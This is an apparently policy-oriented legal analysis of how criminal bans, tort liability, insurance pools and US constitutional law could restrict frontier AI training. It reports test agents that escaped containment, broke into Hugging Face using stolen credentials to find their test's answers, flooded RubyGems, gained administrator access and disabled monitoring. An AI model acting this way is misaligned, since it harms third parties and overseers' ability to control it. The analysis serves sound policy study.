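Senate Bill 1493, which Tennessee legislators filed for the 2026 session, would make it a felony to "knowingly train" an AI system to do certain things. These include plainly harmful behaviour, such as encouraging suicide, but also ordinary chatbot features, such as providing emotional support in open-ended conversation or simulating a human being. The offence would be a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years.

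The bill defines the crime by what the developer trains the model to do. This solves the timing problem, because the training instructions and example conversations would show the developer's purpose during the training run. The bill also requires knowledge, so a developer would not be liable if its model unexpectedly acted like a friend to a user.

But the list is far too broad. Developers train nearly every general-purpose chatbot to reply kindly to someone who is upset, and a prosecutor could call that training it to give emotional support. A frontier model that never gave emotional support would be legal however well it could hack. The Tennessee bill is a useful example of how to write a training offence, but it would do nothing about the dangers that S. 5493 is meant to prevent.

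### When the head of a company is responsible

Prosecutors could avoid the problem of the doubtful engineer by charging executives instead. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of certain offences because she had the authority to prevent them and did not, even if she took no part.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain whose Baltimore warehouse had rats. He had delegated the cleaning but had the power to make sure it was done. He was fined $250. An executive can escape conviction if she was powerless to prevent the violation. In 2016, a federal appeals court approved three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew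 the eggs were contaminated.

For AI, this would stop a chief executive from avoiding liability by never asking for test results. Junior staff would also be freer to write down their doubts. But Park's offence was a misdemeanour, and courts are unlikely to extend the doctrine to a crime that carries 20 years in prison. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a reason to require proof that a gun owner knew what his weapon could do. A legislature could instead create a minor offence for officers who fail to prevent a prohibited run, and keep long sentences for people who knowingly order one.

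### Deterrence and what it might cost

Prison should deter frontier developers better than it deters most offenders. There are few such developers, their leaders are well known, and a large training run takes months and involves many potential witnesses. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, so a shorter sentence for an offence that prosecutors can prove, such as breaking a compute limit, would probably deter more than 20 years for one that they can't.

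Prosecutors could also enforce a criminal law after an unsympathetic President leaves office. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, which is longer than one presidential term, so a developer that relied on one administration's inaction could face charges from the next unless it obtained a pardon first. Prosecutorial discretion also makes a broad ban dangerous under a vindictive government, because if most frontier developers are arguably breaking the law, the Justice Department can choose which one to prosecute.

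One drawback of criminal liability is that it encourages concealment. If S. 5493 were law, a developer that reported to California under SB 53 that its model had broken into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would also be providing evidence that it possessed a banned system. Employees could refuse to answer questions, because the Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. Developers might also stop running the tests most likely to find a banned trait.

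Aviation regulators deal with this by separating mistakes from crimes. A pilot who reports her own unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes. Congress could offer AI developers something similar by barring prosecutors from using an incident report against the person who promptly filed it. If the offence covered only deliberately concealing or continuing a violation, honest reporters would have much less to fear.

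Developers would lose staff too. Some researchers would move to universities or to countries without a ban, and the most cautious might leave first, since they would take the legal risk most seriously. Losing them would be bad for safety if developers kept working on permitted models, though much less so if the law had already stopped the dangerous work.

Several current employees of leading AI companies, who would bear these risks themselves, endorsed the bill, along with outside experts. One of the employees, Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz, said that a ban on developing superintelligence would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Someone who thinks that the present course will probably end in catastrophe would consider missing incident reports and departing engineers minor harms by comparison.

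Some of the bill's opponents acknowledge the danger. Gary Marcus could accept a temporary pause but rejects a permanent ban by one country. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also opposes the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". In September he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi. An American criminal law cannot substitute for such an agreement, because American police cannot make arrests in China.

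The case for some criminal penalty is still strong, since a developer that expects enormous profits may ignore anything milder. It is strongest for deliberate breaches of a rule when developers can check in advance whether they comply. The precursor offence in S. 5493 combines uncertain definitions with a recklessness standard and long sentences, so it seems more likely than a narrower crime to lead people to hide evidence.

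### Company A under a criminal ban

Under S. 5493, prosecutors could most easily charge Company A with breaking the pause, because they would only have to prove the size of the run. To use the precursor ban, they would normally have to wait until the model showed a listed trait. Company A's plan to have the model help design its successor would then be strong evidence against it, and using the model only internally for six months would be no defence. Tennessee's bill would apply only if the company knowingly trained the model to do something on that bill's list, such as comforting people.

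## Civil liability compared with restriction in advance

A civil claimant has an easier job than a prosecutor because she only needs to show that her case is more likely true than not, and she doesn't have to wait for Congress to pass an AI statute. Judges made most of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, in disputes over things like carts and dynamite, and can apply it to AI models today. Claimants usually ask for money after the harm, but they can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. California requested one against OpenAI in November 2026.

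### Four ways to sue a developer

| Legal theory | What the claimant must prove | Can it cover a model that nobody outside the company uses? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused injury or damage | Yes |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused injury or damage | Rarely, because the developer must normally have supplied the product to someone |
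| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused injury or damage, however careful the developer was | Yes, if a court accepts that frontier AI is such an activity |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interferes with a right that the public shares | Yes |

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on its cost. Suppose that properly isolating a test environment costs $2 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of $500 million in damage. That is $5 million in expected damage, so a developer that skips the isolation is probably negligent. It can't avoid liability just by showing that its rivals were equally careless, although judges treat industry practice as evidence. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires may help claimants, because a developer that ignored its own published rules will struggle to show that its conduct was reasonable.

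In negligence cases, American courts usually refuse to compensate financial losses if the claimant suffered no injury or property damage, and this gap matters for computer attacks. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover income they had lost after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company that paid engineers to investigate an AI break-in might face the same objection, though it could reply that the intruder had damaged its files.

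Product liability is the natural claim against a chatbot that the public can use. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI after a teenager's suicide. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A woman whose stalker used ChatGPT has claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. All these cases concern a product on sale. They may make developers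 more careful about what they release, but a model still in training has no customers who could sue.

Strict liability for dangerous activities, such as blasting rock, could also cover training and testing. Under the test that many American courts use, the activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Developers' own warnings help claimants meet this test, as would proof that frontier models are difficult to control. But judges rarely extend strict liability to new activities, and a developer would say that ordinary precautions, such as a better test environment, remove most of the risk. That defence, however, amounts to admitting that a developer without those precautions was negligent.

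Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

Under each of these theories, the claimant must connect the developer's conduct to the harm, normally by showing that the harm would not have happened without that conduct.

Victims must show that the model probably made the difference, which is hard when a criminal used it. Suppose a terrorist would have had a 30 per cent chance of making a working bioweapon without the model, and had a 50 per cent chance with it. If he succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is (50 − 30) ÷ 50, or 40 per cent. Because this is below 50 per cent, the victims lose, even though the model raised the danger by two-thirds. The developer may also argue that the terrorist's deliberate crime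 breaks the chain of responsibility. Courts are less likely to accept this when the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that tested its model for exactly this danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Sometimes the victims cannot identify the model that was used. A developer that hosts its own model may have logs of what users asked it, but nobody logs what people do with published weights on their own machines. If the attacker used a model distilled from another company's, a court would have to decide whether the original developer had caused the harm.

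Causation is much simpler when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, break into a computer by themselves, because no human criminal intervenes between the developer and the harm. The victim's logs may also record every step.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of this easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the producer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A developer whose model forms part of another company's product can also be liable if the model was the defective part.

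The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a judge can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the judge must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

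The directive is much weaker against a training run. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Property and data used only for work do not count. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a European software company, the company would have had no claim under the directive. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Using a model internally for business in Europe might count as putting it into service, but using it only in California would not.

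A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered claims based on fault and would have helped companies harmed by AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a developer's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each member state's tort law.

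### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 1,200 agents used a message board and roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs, dated 9 to 13 July 2026, and estimated that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

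The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

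The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI should have expected. The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack and deceive, yet removed safeguards during training and experiments and failed to monitor the models properly. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

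California also alleges that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and made about 17,000 edits to the site DseWiki. RubyGems had to stop registering new users for several days in May. If OpenAI's monitoring had caught this activity, the company could have stopped the tests weeks before the July attack. This allegation is probably the strongest part of the state's case, because it doesn't require a judge to decide how predictable AI models are in general.

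After the break-in, several states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

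### What California wants from the court

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His claims rest on two old and very general laws.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not have. The other claim is public nuisance, which lawyers first used against problems such as blocked roads and foul-smelling factories. The public right here is roughly the ability to use computers and the internet without being attacked. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

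The state wants orders that would end the alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up profits from the practices, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each of the 17,600 actions counted, it would be $88 million. The deception claim could cost more, because a court may count misleading messages to the public separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. Having to give up profits may matter less than it sounds, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and their earnings would be hard to establish.

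OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Pusateri's complaint of unfairness has some merit. A licensing rule would bind every developer, while a lawsuit affects only the developer that had an accident, or whose accident became known. California features OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents prominently in its case, and other companies may decide to admit less as a result.

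### Whether an injunction could restrict development

An injunction could affect how OpenAI trains models. A judge could bar the company from testing models that can hack until an outside expert has approved the test environment, which would delay some of its work because testing is part of development. The judge could also require constant monitoring of training runs, or forbid OpenAI to remove certain safeguards during experiments.

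State officials have an advantage in getting such an order early. Under California case law, if a statute authorises injunctions and the state shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the public interest outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. In California, an order not to do something normally stays in force during an appeal, while an order to do something is normally suspended. An order not to run certain tests would therefore restrict OpenAI much sooner than an order to build a safer laboratory.

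A general halt to training is much less likely. An injunction has to fit the wrong that the state has proved, and California has alleged careless testing and false promises, not that frontier AI is unlawful in itself. In its complaint, the state praises AI's potential and asks for development with adequate controls. OpenAI will also argue that it has fixed the problem and that an injunction cannot punish past conduct. The later incidents, including a report from October that internal agents had disabled monitoring, help the state answer this.

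Four non-profit groups are seeking the general halt that California has not requested. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), Public Citizen, one of the four, describes the narrower aim of stopping advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

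The groups, as private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law, must show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may well get past this stage.

The merits will be harder. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups list incidents involving several companies, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents could justify orders to control agents better, but a freeze would require the judge to accept predictions about future models and decide policy for an entire industry. California judges sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law for complex policy questions that belong to the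 legislature. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful about suing to prevent an AI disaster, and their doubts seem right in the case of a freeze.

### Bills that would change developers' liability

Two bills in the US Senate take opposite approaches to liability. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. Developers could not use contract terms to take away users' rights. The bill would settle whether software is a product, but it would do little about models that no one outside the company uses.

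Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents on how its model works and where it fails. The bill makes sense for a misread X-ray, because the doctor can check the AI's answer. It would not protect a developer whose agents broke into another company.

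Neither bill had become law by November 2026, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again in the new Congress.

### Shavell's test

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate. Shavell compares the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

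Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them. Frontier developers know more than regulators about their own models. California, for example, learned about most of OpenAI's 80 incidents from OpenAI. But OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, so its advantage was smaller than it should have been. An official who can demand test results from every developer might also notice a pattern that no single company can see.

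The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm has many possible causes, affects each victim only slightly, or appears years later. Harm involving AI is sometimes easy to trace, as when Hugging Face was able to link thousands of actions to their source. But someone whose data leaked after an AI-assisted hack may never learn that a model was involved. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court in which to sue.

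Liability is usually cheaper to administer than licensing, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. This is a strong argument against licensing most software, but it matters much less for frontier AI if, as Belfield expected, only five to ten companies would need a licence.

That leaves the injurer's ability to pay, and here liability fails badly for the largest risks. Imagine a training run with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is:

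0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If the developer is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The developer bears 5 per cent of the expected harm. Suppose it could halve the risk by spending $200 million. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would save the developer only $25 million in expected liability, so a company that cared only about money would refuse.

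Some developers are worth far more than $50 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and at that value the company would bear half of the expected harm in the example. However, much of a young company's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make later. A trillion-dollar disaster would probably wipe out those profits, and with them most of the money that victims could collect. Executives also have reasons to avoid a catastrophe that don't come from the law, including their own survival.

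Under Shavell's analysis, a society can use both civil liability and restriction in advance. If regulators lack information and companies can't pay for the harm they cause, each system can partly correct the other's weakness.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI and award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The size of the award would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

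In the example above, the developer would not pay for $950 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same run also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same danger. If a court set punitive damages for the small accident at $9.5 billion ($950 million ÷ 0.1), the developer's expected payment would rise by the missing $950 million. The developer could afford the award and would have a reason to prevent both accidents.

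The Hugging Face break-in looks like such a near miss. It did limited damage, but a similar attack on a hospital network might have killed people. But California cannot seek punitive damages under the Unfair Competition Law. A private claimant in California could seek them in a negligence suit, but would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Weil's approach drops that kind of requirement, so a legislature would probably have to enact it.

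His proposal also faces a constitutional problem. If the break-in had cost Hugging Face $10 million, a $9.5 billion award would be 950 times the loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the victim's loss would satisfy due process. Weil's supporters can cite an earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. The justices took into account the harm that the defendant might have caused, though that defendant had also acted in bad faith.

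An even larger difficulty is that the jury needs an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and no one can reliably produce one. If the chance of a small accident were 1 per cent rather than 10, the right award would be $95 billion, nearly twice what the developer is worth. And if a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no small accident first. Weil's proposal therefore helps most with dangers that have warning signs, but huge awards would also give developers another reason to hide those signs.

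### Insurance and shared pools

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers who stood to lose billions would want to inspect a developer's security and testing, and they would charge careless developers more. Insurers might hire better experts than a government could.

Insurers can run out of money too. With a $50 billion policy, victims of a $1 trillion disaster could recover at most $100 billion, including everything the developer owns. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants, Anthropic has warned investors, in the documents for its planned sale of shares, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a law required full cover before training, no one could buy it and the run could not begin. Weil accepts that result for a run whose risks are too large to insure. But such a requirement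 is in effect a licence, with an insurer rather than an official deciding whether training can go ahead.

The rules for rocket launches are a more moderate version. Before it gets a licence, an American launch company must hold insurance for the largest loss that regulators consider reasonably likely, up to $500 million. The government may then cover some claims above that amount. But it is much harder for regulators to estimate what an AI model might do than where a rocket might fall.

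Another option is a shared liability pool, like the one for American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress decides how to handle any damage beyond it. Such a pool gives companies a reason to watch each other, since each pays for the others' accidents.

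A pool for frontier AI would have few members. If six developers each promised $20 billion, they would raise $120 billion, or 12 per cent of the harm in the example. They would also have to find the money just after a disaster, when investors might be selling shares in all of them. The cap on liability is also a subsidy, because the public bears the losses above it. Congress accepted this in 1957 to get private companies to build reactors, but a government that wants to slow AI down would have no reason to offer a similar cap.

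### Whether liability can replace a licence

People who prefer liability have a good case against relying on officials. A regulator has to predict which models are dangerous, using tests that may not work, whereas a court can look at what happened. Tort law covers dangers that no legislator thought to list. It also has no compute threshold, so it applies to small, efficient models as readily as to very large ones. California's suit shows that tort law can reach unreleased models inside a laboratory, which SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly do not restrict. Liability also lets companies train harmless models without waiting for permission.

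Liability also produces information, because a claimant can use a lawsuit to force the developer to hand over emails and test results. This evidence may help legislators write better rules. California has complained that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, but a judge can order the company to produce the rest.

The case for a licence rests on disasters that money cannot repair. Compensation cannot help people who have died, and in the worked example it would cover at most a twentieth of the loss. No level of damages will deter a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger, because it doesn't expect to pay them. Lawsuits are also slow. California sued four months after the break-in, which is quick for a lawsuit, but OpenAI released a new flagship model in that time.

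Supporters of liability can rightly reply that a licensing office may underestimate the danger just as badly, and that it has no money at stake. This is a reason to keep liability alongside a licence, but a $50 billion company still could not pay $1 trillion. Liability could reasonably be the main control on harms that developers can afford to pay for, such as most hacking incidents, but for larger harms it can only supplement a power to stop the activity beforehand.

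A legislature that uses both licensing and liability has to decide whether a licensed developer can still be sued. Companies will want the licence to protect them, and legislators may have to grant some protection to win their support. Shavell thought that obeying a regulation should not automatically excuse a company, since it may know of a danger that the regulator missed. That advice seems sound for frontier AI, because developers know so much more than officials about their own models.

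### Company A's liability

If Company A's model broke into another company's computers during the six months of internal use, the victim could sue for negligence, and California could seek an injunction restricting further testing. Product liability would probably not apply until Company A supplied the model to someone. If Company A were worth $50 billion, the threat of damages would give it far too little reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster.

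## US constitutional limits on restricting AI training

Because damages cannot repair the largest harms, a legislature may want to prevent some training runs. Developers would challenge such a law in US courts, where they could argue that it restricts speech, that an agency has exceeded the power Congress gave it, that the government owes them a hearing or compensation, or that a state has no right to legislate on the subject. No court has decided whether a government may forbid a company to train an AI model, so both sides would have to argue from older cases, such as those about encryption software, newspapers and nuclear power.

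### Computer code as speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code on the internet. He needed an export licence because the government treated encryption software as a weapon. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996) a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, since programmers read source code to learn how a method works, much as mathematicians read equations. The panel found the licensing rules unlawful because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked a firm deadline and proper court review.

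The panel stressed that it was not protecting all software. It expressly left open whether machine-readable object code is protected, although Mark and Scher read the decision as denying that protection. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. *Bernstein* therefore binds no other court, although lawyers still cite it.

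Later courts accepted that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for his course, and an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had published a program for defeating DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that the program was speech but found that the law targeted its function rather than its message. Mark and Scher list similar government victories in cases about nuclear simulation software and files for 3D-printed guns.

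Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. That protection may be weaker in a company than in a university. They expect the amendment not to protect a model's weights, because nobody can read trillions of numbers or uses them to explain ideas. Published research would get the strongest protection.

Developers have a decent argument that model weights can be protected speech. The *Corley* judges remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would deserve the same protection as one in English, so weights can't be ruled out just because they are hard to read. A language model is also built to produce text, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026, it argued that developing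 a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled on that argument.

The government would reply that weights convey nothing until somebody runs the model. Mark and Scher think courts will protect a model's output as the user's speech, not the model's. The public also has a right to receive speech, but this helps a developer challenge restrictions on release more than restrictions on training, because the public isn't yet using a model that is still being trained.

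### Whether a limit on training restricts speech

Even if weights are not speech, a developer could object that it uses training to make something that produces speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. An exemption meant that only a few of the largest papers paid the tax. A compute threshold also burdens an input and affects only a few large companies.

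But Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a compute limit could apply equally to a model that writes essays and one that designs proteins. The government would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the law behind the closure had nothing to do with selling books.

If a judge found that the law burdened speech, the result would depend largely on whether the law was content-neutral. A content-based law restricts speech because of its topic or message and must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws meet this standard. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

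A compute limit looks content-neutral, because officials can count operations without reading anything the model writes. A test for bioweapon instructions is more vulnerable to challenge, because officials have to judge the text. A cap that stops many harmless models may therefore be easier to defend in court than a test aimed only at dangerous ones. A court could still object that the cap stops too many harmless models, especially if the limit is as low as the treaty draft's 10²⁴ FLOP.

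Supporters of a limit on AI training gained a useful precedent in January 2025. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and gave weight to the government's predictions about national security. Developers would point out that the law dealt with a foreign adversary's access to Americans' data, a more familiar danger than losing control of a model.

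Mark and Scher think some restrictions could pass even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, even without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. By analogy, Congress could restrict models that help people make biological weapons, though some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative. The analogy is weaker for open release than they suggest, because the Court emphasised that people remained free to speak independently of the groups, and a company that publishes model weights for everyone is acting independently.

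Critics of mandatory safety tests also argue on technical grounds that a rule about dangerous conduct could end up shaping opinions. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Changes that developers make to pass a narrow safety test might likewise alter what the model says about politics. Mark and Scher answer that better understanding of models would reduce such side effects. That is probably true, but it would not help a government that had to defend its rule today.

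### Bans, licences and secret research

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after the speech. A *classic* prior restraint forbids publication outright, while an *administrative* one requires a licence before publication.

| Measure | Likely treatment | What the government would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
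| A ban on training above a compute threshold | A rule about conduct that may burden speech | An important interest and a reasonable fit |
| A licence to release a model | An administrative prior restraint, if the model is speech | Clear standards, a prompt decision and court review; perhaps also the burden of proof |
| An order not to publish AI research | A classic prior restraint | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

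A general ban on large training runs probably isn't a prior restraint, because it stops a company from building something rather than from publishing it. But Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium would come dangerously close to a classic prior restraint if courts decide that the First Amendment protects AI. A developer could also argue that the ban restricts speech more completely than a censor would, because a model that nobody may train can never produce any text. No court has had to choose between these views.

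*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a closer precedent for licences to release a model. It concerned a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly, with prompt court review, and to prove that a film was not protected by the First Amendment. For frontier AI, putting the burden of proof on the government would remove a licence's main advantage, which is that the developer carries that burden.

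The government may be able to avoid the burden. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), three justices said that a city licensing sex shops did not have to carry it, because officials were not judging the content of any book or film and the businesses had a strong incentive to go to court themselves. A licence that depended on a developer's security would fit this reasoning better than one that depended on a chatbot's answers. Mark and Scher recommend putting the burden on the government anyway. That would make the licensing law easier to defend in court, but it would also let through a larger number of dangerous models.

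Secrecy rules for research would face the strictest test. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", even if the person who discovers it has never worked for the government. Congress could apply the same rule to research on AI algorithms, but officials would have to enforce it by stopping people from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

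In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won a rare order from a judge in Wisconsin stopping a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Secrecy can be valuable long before anyone could prove immediate damage. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. An AI discovery might matter as much, and its importance might be as hard to prove in time. The government would have a stronger legal position if it made secrecy a condition of using its money or chips. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against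 a former CIA officer who had published a book without clearance.

### The power an agency needs from Congress

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress before making major policy changes. The Environmental Protection Agency had used its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Court ruled that those words were not clear enough to allow such a large change. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would also raise a major question.

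The Court showed similar caution towards presidential power in February 2026, when it ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the President "regulate" imports. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The ruling leaves the Act's sanctions powers in place, but a President who tried to build a domestic licensing system under the Act would probably lose.

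Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They did so for forty years under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If Congress required a licence to "deploy" a model and the agency decided that this included internal use, judges would now decide for themselves what "deploy" means, rather than ask whether the agency's reading was reasonable.

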